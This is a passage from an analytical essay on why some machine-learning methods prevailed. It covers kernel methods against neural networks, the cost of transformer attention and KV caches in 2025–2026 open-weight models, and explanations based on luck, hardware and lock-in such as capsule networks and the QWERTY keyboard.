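The same limitation applies to many smoother functions. *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022) cites a proof that kernels of this type need about *d*ᵏ examples to learn a polynomial of degree *k* in *d* inputs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs, so even a polynomial of degree two would require about nine million examples. The convolutional kernels reached 90% with far fewer because their designers had built in knowledge of how pictures are organised.

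### "Exponential sub-optimality"

Ganguli and Constantinescu also proved that the gap can grow exponentially with the depth of a network, even for a function of one input. They start with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and apply it repeatedly to its own output. Each further application doubles the number of peaks, so L applications produce a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) peaks. A network with L layers, each two units wide, can represent this sawtooth exactly.

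The NTK favours smooth functions, and learning a wave with *k* peaks takes a number of examples proportional to *k*². For the sawtooth with L layers, that number grows as 4^L, while the best possible procedure needs at most about L⁴, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. At 12 layers, 4^L is about 17 million and L⁴ is about 21,000. Ganguli and Constantinescu call this gap exponential sub-optimality.

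The proof covers only the number of examples, not the computing needed to learn from them. Ganguli and Constantinescu tried to train networks on the sawtooth, but once it had about five layers or more, the networks did no better than always predicting the average, whatever the width, step size or training procedure. The result therefore shows that the NTK fails to use information in the examples, but not that a trained network can use it.

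On smooth waves, the NTK matched or beat the network. With 5,000 examples, its error was around 10⁻¹¹, compared with around 10⁻⁷ for the network. Real tasks lie somewhere between smooth waves and sawtooths, but the theorem doesn't establish where.

### Kernels that learn features

If feature learning is what kernels lack, adding it to them should help. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced a way to do this, called a recursive feature machine. The program first trains an ordinary kernel predictor f. It then measures how strongly the predictions respond to each input by averaging over the training examples:

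M = average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ,

where ∇f(x) now lists how fast the prediction changes with each input. The program multiplies the inputs by a power of M, usually the square root or fourth root, and trains the kernel again. It repeats the two steps up to about ten times and keeps the version that does best on separate data.

Suppose there are two inputs and the first predictor is f(x) = 3x₁. Its gradient is (3, 0) everywhere, so M has a 9 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the inputs by the square root of M triples the first and sets the second to zero. Two examples that differ only in the second input are now identical when the kernel compares them, so the training data no longer has to cover variation in that input.

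On a collection of tabular benchmarks, recursive feature machines generally beat trees and neural networks. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* reports that recursive feature machines took 3,600 hours of computing and the other methods took 20,000. The 20,000 hours may be a total for many methods, in which case each of them did not necessarily take longer than recursive feature machines.

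*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to large tables by combining it with a decision tree. At each branch, the program finds the direction in the data that most affects the predictions and divides the rows in half along it. It stops when each group has at most 60,000 rows, then trains a separate recursive feature machine on each group. This splits a million rows into 32 groups of 31,250. Each group's kernel matrix takes up 3.9 GB, compared with 4 TB for the whole table, and solving all 32 problems directly takes about a thousandth as much arithmetic as solving the whole table that way.

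xRFM's training time grows as *n* log *n* and its prediction time as log *n*, much as for ordinary trees. It can also learn different features for different groups of data, which helps when, for instance, one set of columns matters for young patients and another for old ones. In tests on 300 tables, it was the most accurate of 32 methods at predicting numbers and came third at classification.

These results suggest that a kernel method can compete when it learns features and the computing it needs grows slowly with the amount of data. However, the results come from tables, where M is small. A table with 100 columns needs a matrix of 10,000 numbers, but a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels would need one of about 23 billion, or 91 GB. Applying the same method to photographs would therefore bring back the memory problem, this time because of the number of pixels.

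### Separating cost from merit

The computation needed for a kernel matrix can't explain why people preferred neural networks for photographs in 2012. The Gaussian kernel was practical to compute on a data set the size of CIFAR-10, but it misclassified more than 40% of the pictures, and the accurate neural kernels did not exist yet. Computing limits mattered more for speech and for data without a known layout, where random features later allowed kernels to match ordinary networks.

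Needing more examples is also a cost, so the two explanations overlap. The exponents that Vyas and colleagues measured allow a rough estimate of this cost. Suppose the network and its NTK have the same error with 1,000 examples. To cut that error to a quarter, the network would need about 91,000 examples and the NTK about 671,000. At the 2.25 cents per picture implied by the earlier estimate for ImageNet, the labels would cost about $2,000 for the network and $15,000 for the NTK. If the ten-layer kernel takes 300 GPU-hours for 60,000 pictures, computing its matrix for 671,000 would add about $94,000.

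If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the kernel's computing bill would fall below $100, but the $13,000 difference in labeling costs would remain. Even unlimited computing would not remove it, because it reflects how well each method learns. The difference would disappear if labels were free, as they nearly are when a program learns to predict the next word of existing text. The limits would then be the available text and computing, and an engineer using the method that needs seven times as many examples would still run out of text sooner than one using the other method.

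## 2017 to 2026: transformers and the price of processing sequences

When labels are free, as in predicting the next word of a text, computing power is usually the main limit, so a method that processes more text for the same money has a large advantage. Transformers had that advantage over the recurrent networks that people used before 2017. They train faster because they process all positions in a text at once, but they compare every position with every other, which becomes expensive in long texts. Since 2025, developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) have repeatedly changed their designs to reduce that expense.

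### Why recurrent networks train slowly

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time. After each word it updates its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far:

h_t = tanh(W h_{t−1} + U x_t),

where x_t represents word number t, W and U hold the weights, and tanh is a curve that keeps the numbers between −1 and 1. The most successful version, long short-term memory (LSTM), adds gates that control what the hidden state keeps.

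In a recurrent network, a GPU can't calculate the fiftieth hidden state until it has the forty-ninth. A 50-word sentence therefore takes 50 steps in a row, and backpropagation takes another 50 in reverse. Each step involves too little arithmetic to use the whole GPU. Engineers can process many sentences at once, but Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues pointed out in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) that memory limits how many long ones fit. They proposed the transformer, which uses attention instead of a recurrent hidden state.

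In an attention layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value for each position, all of them lists of numbers. The output at position *i* is a weighted average of the values:

oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d_k) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d_k)

and d_k is the length of a key. Suppose one query has scores of 2, 0 and 0 with three positions, whose values are 10, 4 and 1. The weights are then about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the output is 8.4, close to the value at the best-matching position.

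The outputs in one layer don't depend on each other, so a GPU can calculate them all at once as large matrix multiplications. But *n* positions form *n*² pairs. Vaswani and colleagues give the computation per layer as proportional to *n*²*d* for attention and *nd*² for a recurrent network, where *d* is how many numbers represent each position. With *d* = 512, as in their smaller model, that gives:

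| Length of text | Attention | Recurrent network | Steps in a row (attention / recurrent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 million | 13 million | 1 / 50 |
| 512 | 134 million | 134 million | 1 / 512 |
| 100,000 | 5.1 trillion | 26 billion | 1 / 100,000 |

For single sentences, attention needs less arithmetic and also removes the wait. At 100,000 positions it needs about 200 times as much arithmetic.

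### Translation with less computing

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation. They scored it with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches human ones. These are the results for English to German:

| System | BLEU | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT (recurrent) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| ConvS2S, several models combined | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
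| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base transformer beat GNMT at English-to-German translation with a seventh of the computing. It trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs, which would cost $144 at an assumed $1.50 per GPU-hour. From English to French, it scored 38.1 BLEU, below the 39.2 to 40.6 of earlier single models. The big transformer scored 41.0 with less than a quarter of the computing of any of those earlier models.

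Vaswani and colleagues estimated the number of operations from training time and the number of GPUs, so their figures include time when the chips were partly idle. This suits a comparison of costs, because buyers pay for idle chips too. The rivals' figures come from other teams with other equipment, so small differences mean little, but a sevenfold difference is hard to dismiss. Because the transformer was both cheaper and more accurate, the German results can't show which advantage mattered more to its adopters.

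### An advantage that grows with computing

The prediction loss of a language model measures how badly it predicts the next token, and it falls in a regular way as training computing C increases:

loss = E + aC^−α,

where E is a floor that no amount of computing can remove and α is the scaling exponent. Researchers call this a scaling law. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that developers put most extra computing into larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow at the same rate, a rule known by the name of their model, Chinchilla. A hundred times as much computing should then go into ten times as many weights and ten times as much text.

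Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared how transformers and LSTMs scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Given their loss floor of 1.9 and measured scaling exponent of 0.093, lowering the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 takes about 27 times as much computing for a transformer and about 100 times as much for an LSTM.

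Gundlach and colleagues estimated that transformers had about a 77-fold advantage over LSTMs at 2017 compute budgets. Extrapolating to 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, even for a developer who followed Kaplan's rule. Correcting that rule reduced it by another factor of 3.7. Most of the other improvements they tested, such as better activation functions, each reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and together these changes had almost no effect on the scaling exponent.

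If they are right, the transformer's lead depends partly on how cheap computing is. A laboratory with a small budget could have tested both methods and concluded that the transformer was only a moderate improvement. But they extrapolate far beyond their experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023. Their LSTMs had only one layer, and few people have studied how best to enlarge LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

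### Memory for every user

Attention removes the wait only when the whole text is available, as in training. A transformer still writes its answers one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The program stores these in memory, in what engineers call the key–value cache. Its size per token is

2 × layers × key–value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

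For each token, a transformer's cache stores a key and a value for every key–value head in every layer, where heads are separate attention calculations within a layer. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test model with 109 billion weights, 41 layers, 4 key–value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, its cache takes up 83,968 bytes per token. In each layer, 64 query heads share the 4 key–value heads. If each query head had its own keys and values, the cache would be 16 times as large.

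Suppose a server has eight GPUs with 80 GB each. The weights take up 218 GB at two bytes each, which leaves 422 GB for users:

| Tokens of context per user | Cache per user | Users who fit |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.67 GB | 628 |
| 128,000 | 10.7 GB | 39 |
| 1,000,000 | 84 GB | 5 |

The server costs the same in every row, so the longest contexts cost over a hundred times as much per user as the shortest. The chips also have to read a user's whole cache for every new token. They can read the weights once for a whole batch of users, but they have to read each user's cache separately.

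The arithmetic grows too. Comparing positions takes *s*/6*h* times as much arithmetic as the rest of a standard transformer layer, where *s* is the length of the text in tokens and *h* is how many numbers represent each token (*Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs*, 2023). A language model can skip half of these comparisons, because a token uses only earlier ones (*CWM*, 2025). With that saving and *h* = 3,072, the comparisons add less than 3% to the arithmetic for 1,000 tokens, equal the rest at about 37,000, and take 27 times as much as the rest at a million. The *n*² term was therefore a minor concern for most people translating sentences, but it became a serious expense when people began giving models entire code repositories as input.

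### FlashAttention and mixture-of-experts

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes attention faster without reducing the number of operations. For 100,000 tokens, the weights wᵢⱼ of a single head form a table of ten billion numbers, or 20 GB. Moving that table in and out of main memory takes longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention instead works through the keys and values in small blocks that fit in the GPU's fast memory. It keeps running totals of exp(score) × value and exp(score), then divides the first by the second at the end. It never stores the full table, and the result is the same as before apart from rounding.

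A *mixture-of-experts* model reduces the arithmetic in the rest of the layer. It replaces one large block of weights with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model with 229.9 billion weights that uses 8 of 256 experts per layer, so only 9.8 billion weights are used for each token. A forward pass therefore takes about 20 billion operations per token, whereas it would take about 460 billion if it used every weight.

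All 229.9 billion weights must still be in memory, because the next token may need any of them. Mixture-of-experts thus uses more memory to save computing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from earlier research that it roughly halves the computing needed to reach a given loss. The saving is much smaller than the 23-fold difference between total and active weights, because a large model that uses few of its weights at a time is less accurate than one that uses them all.

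### Sparse and linear attention

*Sparse attention* lets each token use only some of the earlier ones. In the design by Lai and colleagues, a small index scores all the earlier tokens and picks 16 blocks of 128, or 2,048 tokens, for ordinary attention to process. With a context of about a million (2²⁰) tokens, full attention takes 17.2 billion operations per token in each layer. Attention to the selected blocks takes 67 million, and the index takes 537 million if its keys also have 128 numbers. The total falls by a factor of 28.4, the saving Lai and colleagues report.

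The index accounts for nearly 90% of the remaining arithmetic, and its work over a whole text still grows as *n*². By the same formula, the saving can't exceed 32-fold at any length. The design also makes the cache about an eighth larger, because it adds index keys and must keep every earlier block in case a later token selects it.

*Linear attention* does remove most of the cache. It leaves out the exponential, so the output becomes

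Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ)vⱼ = Sᵢqᵢ, where Sᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ.

S is a square matrix. The program adds each new token to S and then discards the token's key and value, so memory use stays constant and time grows in proportion to *n*. S resembles the hidden state of a recurrent network, but training is faster because the updates are simple enough for a GPU to compute in large chunks. State-space layers such as Mamba also keep a state of fixed size, and the input determines what they retain.

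A fixed state stored as a 128 × 128 table of numbers can return exact values for at most 128 unrelated keys, so a long text soon overloads it. Developers therefore mix layers that need less computation with some full attention. According to *HySparse* (2026), Nemotron and Jamba combine full attention with Mamba, while Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS combine it with sliding-window attention, which lets each token use only the most recent tokens.

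### MiniMax's two reversals

The Chinese company MiniMax built its first large model of 2025 mostly from linear-attention layers. In October 2025 it returned to full attention in every layer of its next major model, M2. MiniMax (2025) explained that the earlier hybrid had matched full attention on standard benchmarks but, at a larger scale, was clearly weaker at reasoning that combines several facts. Its engineers devised substitute tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed, but they could not tell whether those tests would still predict real performance in a larger model.

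Linear attention also lacked mature software. It was more sensitive to rounding, and engineers had not yet worked out how to reuse stored results when many requests begin with the same text. MiniMax thought these problems could be solved, but solving them and checking for hidden faults would have taken additional labour and computing. The company refused to give up quality for a lower price because it saw no value in a useless model, even a free one.

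MiniMax had also tried sliding windows for M2. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that the company continued training several versions on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The losses showed up mainly in long texts:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
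| Translation learned from material in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| Repairing software (SWE-verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, telecoms | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Customer service, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about sliding windows. Attention weights normally add up to one, so a token has to put weight somewhere even when nothing in its window is relevant. MiMo's developers added a learned term to the denominator that lets the weights add up to less than one, and their hybrid then matched or beat full attention. MiniMax denied that this constraint had caused its own trouble. It had converted a partly trained model to sliding windows, and found that the heads that retrieve distant information had formed early in training and hardly changed afterwards. A model trained with windows from the start may not have that problem.

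MiniMax reversed itself again in 2026, when it adopted the sparse attention described by Lai and colleagues for its M3 model. It did so mainly because of the computation full attention needs at a context length of a million tokens, which is more than five times M2's limit. Sparse attention also keeps the ordinary attention formula, so the company could reuse most of its software. On H800 GPUs, the new design processed a million-token prompt 14.2 times as fast as full attention and generated answers 7.6 times as fast.

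Lai and colleagues found little loss of accuracy in their 109-billion-weight test model. Trained from scratch, the sparse version beat full attention on 24 of 30 benchmarks. A version converted late in training did better on 14, worse on 15 and the same on one. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, the converted model scored 0.6 points lower than full attention on one collection of tests and 0.1 higher on another. It lost 2.1 points on finding and ranking relevant passages. These results are reassuring but not conclusive, because MiniMax's first hybrid had also looked fine on benchmarks.

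### Kimi Linear and other hybrids

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, chose linear attention in the same month that MiniMax gave it up. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025) uses three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, so only a quarter of the layers have a cache that grows with the text. This saves about 75% of the cache memory on long texts. For each new key, a linear layer looks up what its state already holds and writes only the difference between that and the new value, while old information gradually fades.

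Moonshot wanted to reduce the computation and memory that long contexts need. *Kimi Linear* reports that the hybrid lost no accuracy in the main comparison, scoring 51.0 against 47.2 for full attention. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) supports the hybrid's proportions, recommending three to six linear layers per full-attention layer, though it tested only models with up to 1.3 billion weights and contexts of 4,096 tokens.

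The design was also used in a much larger model. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes Kimi K3 as essentially the same model enlarged from 48 billion weights to 2.8 trillion, which made it the biggest open-weight model. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro replaced the remaining full attention with sparse attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that uses Kimi's linear layer in the same three-to-one ratio, and gives the growing cache as the reason. In trials, models with 5 to 15 billion weights scored about 2 to 6 points higher in mathematics with Kimi's layer than with an older kind of linear layer.

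Less arithmetic does not always make a model faster. In *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), a sliding-window hybrid and a linear-attention hybrid generated text at 0.73 and 0.81 times the speed of full attention with 128,000 tokens of context. The report's own design was 2.3 times as fast as full attention and cut the cache from 18.6 GB to 6.47 GB. The comparison may favor that design, since developers usually tune their own software more carefully than a rival's, but the results fit MiniMax's complaint that theoretical savings can disappear without efficient software.

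### DeepSeek's smaller cache

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, introduced sparse attention in September 2025 with V3.2-Exp. The change reportedly cut the cost of training and serving long contexts by more than half, with similar accuracy on standard tests (Ding, 2026, *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs*). Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot adopted some form of sparse attention during 2026.

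Once attention needed less computing, memory became the larger problem. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computing per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a cache of 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's. The cache for a million tokens therefore takes up 0.89 GB, compared with about 389 GB in DeepSeek's first model.

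Much of the latest saving comes from letting several layers share one set of keys and values and storing most of that set in four-bit numbers. The upper 20 of the model's 40 layers take their keys and values from the output of the 20th layer, so most tokens in a prompt can skip the upper half. The model therefore uses 8 billion weights for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, which suits software agents because they read far more than they write.

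*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls the loss of accuracy from four-bit storage marginal. The new model performed better overall than V4-Flash, but it is considerably larger and had better training data, so the comparison can't isolate how much accuracy the compression lost. DeepSeek (2026) lowered its prices when it released the model, and said it was passing on the savings. Agents repeatedly send their long histories to the model, and charges for reusing that stored text often make up a large share of the bill.

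### Whether sparse attention holds models back

Ding suspects that sparse attention has hidden drawbacks. Open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed models in October 2025, and by Ding's estimate, open-weight models with sparse attention were about six months behind by late 2026. Ding also proves a limit on sparse attention, using a task in which the model must combine bits from all over the input into an address, then look up the entry at that address in a table. A two-layer transformer with full attention can do this exactly, but a sparse transformer with L layers does little better than guessing if each token selects fewer than about N^(1/(L−1)) others, where N is the number of entries in the table.

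With a million entries, that limit is 1,000 tokens for three layers, 100 for four and fewer than two for 40 layers. Real models select about 2,048 tokens per layer and have dozens of layers. Ding also proves that a sparse transformer can solve the task when k^(L−1) is greater than N, where k is the number of tokens each layer selects. With k = 2,048, three layers are enough for a table of four million entries.

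The theorem therefore can't explain why current open models are behind. The timing can't explain it either, because open developers also have less computing power, as Ding acknowledges, and closed developers rarely publish their attention designs. Sparse attention may still reduce accuracy in practice, because a model may not learn a solution it could represent.

### The memory shortage of 2026

These designs use computing and memory in different proportions, so a change in the price of either could change which design is best. In 2026, demand from AI data centres made memory chips scarce and expensive.

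A memory shortage should favour small caches. At an assumed $15 per GB, the memory for one user with a million tokens costs $1,260 with the cache of Lai's test model and $13 with DeepSeek's. Doubling the price would add another $1,260 per user in the first case and $13 in the second. Higher prices therefore make sparse attention that keeps the full cache less attractive and linear attention more attractive.

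There is little evidence that the shortage has changed any design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* names computing, memory, storage and bandwidth as the main obstacle to cheaper service, but attributes this to the spread of long-running agents. DeepSeek had also been shrinking its cache for several generations, so it might have built the same model even if prices had not risen.

Developers still use mixture-of-experts, which requires more memory but less computation. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and DeepSeek made V4.1-Flash considerably larger than V4-Flash while reducing its cache. This makes sense even when memory is expensive, because all users share the weights. At one byte each, V4.1-Flash's 552 billion main weights take up as much memory as the caches of about 620 users with a million tokens each. If the cache were as large per token as in DeepSeek's first model, the caches of two such users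 would take up more memory than the weights.

### When text runs out

The Chinchilla rule assumes that a developer can always find more text. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, so under the rule the training text should roughly double every year. After ten years, developers would need about a thousand times as much text, but web text growing at 3% a year would increase by only about a third. Developers can find text elsewhere or generate it, but otherwise they will have computing power left over.

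The experiments with small fixed collections of text, described earlier, tested ways of using that surplus. Averaging three models worked well for Kim and colleagues, but it would roughly triple the computation and memory needed to run the system, since each model does its own arithmetic and keeps its own cache. An ensemble is therefore a good use of spare training compute only if the developer has few users or can train one smaller model to imitate the ensemble.

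A masked diffusion language model in its basic form also can't reuse a key–value cache when generating text, because every position can draw on later tokens and filling in one token changes the calculations for all the others. If both kinds of model learn about equally well from scarce text, as the results of Xu and colleagues suggest, the autoregressive transformer has an advantage because it can store and reuse its earlier calculations.

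## 2019 to 2026: luck, lock-in and fashion as explanations

Most of the methods that have come to dominate a field since 2012 spend nearly all their computing time multiplying matrices, the operation that graphics processors do most cheaply. The cost explanation predicts this, but so do explanations based on luck, lock-in and fashion. The winning methods may have happened to suit the chips already on sale, the tools and skills built around them may have made switching too expensive, or researchers may have copied one another. Luck and lock-in overlap with cost because both work largely by changing what a method costs, but the three explanations make different predictions about what happens when prices change.

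### Sutton's bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known version of the cost explanation. Researchers plan as if the computing available to them were fixed, so they try to improve their programs by building in human knowledge. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and over slightly longer than a typical research project, methods that can use much more of it overtake those that depend on human knowledge. In 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion, dismaying researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess, and a similar shift happened in Go 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical programs that did far more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

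Machine translation also fits the pattern. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk in which Franz Och of Google showed that translation scores rose by a steady amount each time the training text doubled. The largest system used more than a trillion words and more than a thousand processor cores. Other researchers spent years adding grammar and meaning to such systems, but Google's last statistical translator was still essentially a table of phrases. By 2013, efficient software and cheaper computers had allowed an academic group with modest hardware to win the annual contest for translation into English.

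Sutton's argument favours methods that scale well but gives no way to recognise them in advance. Statistical translation was a general method that improved with more computing, yet neural networks displaced it. Kernel methods can also use thousands of GPU-hours. Without measured scaling exponents, it is easy to call whichever method won the scalable one. The argument is also imprecise about when scalable methods will win. Trees kept their lead on tabular data for about two decades, although the pretrained networks that overtook them did use more computing, as Sutton would expect.

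Cheaper computing also explains less of the recent growth in training computation than Sutton's account implies. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, a fixed budget buys four times as much after four years. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth in the computing used to train notable models, which amounts to about a 280-fold increase over the same period. Developers must have obtained the remaining factor of 70 mainly by spending more, presumably because larger models kept earning the money back or because investors expected them to.

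### The hardware lottery

The price of computing has fallen faster for some kinds of calculation than for others. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title as the name for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is the slow adoption of deep neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but most of the field took deep networks seriously only after people began training them on chips made for video games.

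Software can also favor some methods over others. Lisp and Prolog, the main programming languages of AI until the mid-1990s, were well suited to logical rules but awkward for neural networks. Hooker argues that this helps explain why rule-based AI stayed popular for so long.

An engineer who picks a method that won the hardware lottery is still making a sound choice, because the method does take less money to run. It is lucky because it costs less for reasons unrelated to the method itself. The hardware lottery is therefore still an explanation based on cost, and it competes with the ordinary cost explanation only where the losing method would have done better on equally good hardware.

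Hooker overstates the hardware barrier in writing that training neural networks with several layers on ordinary processors "simply wasn't possible", since LeCun and colleagues had trained LeNet 5 on a workstation in 20 days. Ordinary processors delayed large networks by making them slow and expensive to train. Hooker also admits that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so the evidence has to come from particular ideas that fit existing hardware badly. Hooker's leading modern example is the capsule network.

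### Capsule networks

In an ordinary neural network, each unit outputs a single number. A capsule network, which Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced in 2017, groups units into capsules that each output a short list of numbers. If the list is drawn as an arrow, the arrow's length gives the probability that some object or part is in the picture, and its direction describes the object's position, size and angle. Each capsule predicts the output of every capsule in the next layer, and the network strengthens the connections whose predictions agree with the result.

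A capsule that has detected a wheel might be able to send its output to a "car" capsule or a "face" capsule. It starts by giving each a weight of 0.5. If its prediction's match scores 0.8 with the car capsule and 0 with the face capsule, the weights become e^0.8/(e^0.8 + 1) = 0.69 and 0.31. The network repeats this update a few times for every picture.

Capsule operations involve many small matrices instead of a few large ones. In *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) found that these operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs, because programmers had tuned the GPU software for a small set of standard operations. Tools that write GPU code automatically were unreliable. Even for an ordinary convolution, the code was still eight times too slow after an hour of automatic searching. The best way to run capsules was to assemble them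 from standard operations, which meant moving about a hundred times as much data as the calculation needed.

Capsule networks also had problems that faster code would not have fixed. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested 121 designs to see whether the capsules organised a picture into objects and their parts. In one five-layer design, only about six of the 16 capsules in the fourth layer were still active after training. Capsules in the second and third layers sent their output to fewer than two others on average, and mostly to the same ones whatever the picture showed. During training, the gradients became so small that many capsules stopped learning. The best capsule network had reached 60% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 90% for the best transformers and convolutional networks.

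The 2017 paper led to dozens of follow-up studies despite the slow code, and *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) offered two ways of speeding up the calculation. Capsule networks are therefore weak evidence that a better idea lost because of hardware. Still, the question isn't settled. Ordinary deep networks once had the problem of shrinking corrections too, and quick experiments helped researchers overcome it. With faster code, somebody might have found a similar repair for capsules.

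### How lock-in works

A lucky start can matter long after the original conditions have gone. The economist Brian Arthur showed how in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), using a model in which each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces one of Arthur's examples, in which everyone gets the same payoffs:

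| Previous adopters | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first person chooses A, because 10 is more than 4. That raises A's payoff slightly and leaves B's at 4, so the next person also chooses A, and nobody ever adopts B. If 100 people adopt A, their payoffs total 1,495, compared with 1,885 if they had all adopted B.

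In another version, half the adopters prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. With Puffert's figures, each person gets 2 units more from the preferred technology, and every ten adopters add 1 unit to a technology's payoff. Once either technology is more than 20 adopters ahead, everyone chooses it. On average, chance alone produces a lead of 20 after 400 adopters, and nobody can predict which technology will lead. Arthur's earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), compares this to drivers on an island who can use either side of the road until one side happens to get ahead.

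Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, replied that somebody who owned B could profit by selling it below cost at first and raising the price later. In the first example, the owner could get people to adopt B by paying each adopter the difference between the two payoffs until B no longer needed a subsidy. The payments would total 63 units if nobody had yet adopted A, 207 if 50 people had, and 435 if 100 had. The 63 units are small compared with the 390 that 100 adopters would gain from B.

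The loss from switching thus grows as the incumbent gains adopters, and at some point accepting it becomes a mistake. Once A has 100 adopters, later adopters would do better as a group by choosing B only if there were at least 162 of them. Puffert accepts that foresight and coordination can prevent lock-in but points out that people often lack foresight about new technologies. Someone who does not know that B's payoff will grow faster has no reason to subsidise it.

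### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the standard typewriter keyboard. David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) traced its layout to attempts in the 1860s and 1870s to stop an early machine from jamming. By the 1890s other designs had removed that problem, and some used a layout better suited to English. But schools had begun teaching touch typing on QWERTY machines. Employers bought these machines because typists knew how to use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. David attributed the lock-in to parts that must fit together, costs that fall as a system spreads, and investments that are hard to reverse, such as a typist's training.

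David also assumed that QWERTY was inferior, citing US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's rival keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their later article in *Reason*, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes the Navy study's flaws. The average speed of 14 typists rose by 75% after 83 hours on the Dvorak keyboard, while 18 typists who had extra QWERTY training improved by only 28%. But the study measured the two groups differently, which cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was reportedly in charge of the experiment.

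Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies that found the Dvorak keyboard had an advantage of 2% to 6% at most. If a typist typed 4% faster after 83 hours of retraining, recovering that time would take about 2,200 hours of typing, or roughly a year of full-time work. Some typists might come out ahead, but few employers would pay for a skill that employees can take to another job.

The criticism badly weakens the claim that the market chose the wrong keyboard, but does much less to weaken David's account of how one layout took over. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with the role of typing schools, and offered no evidence that rival manufacturers had trained typists themselves. Lock-in can occur and still cause little inefficiency, so it is hard to recognise from the outcome alone.

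### Chips, software and trained staff

David's conditions hold only partly for machine learning. Railways must agree on a gauge and typists must know the keyboard in front of them, but two companies can use different learning methods without causing each other trouble. Companies that use the same method do share the cost of its tools. A popular method attracts more programmers, who make its software faster and more reliable, which attracts more users.

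Chips are the weakest source of lock-in. They wear out or become obsolete within several years, and the same GPU can train a neural network, a kernel method or boosted trees. Researchers also seem to switch methods more easily than typists switch keyboard layouts. When neural networks arrived in machine translation, much of the field learned to use them within a few years.

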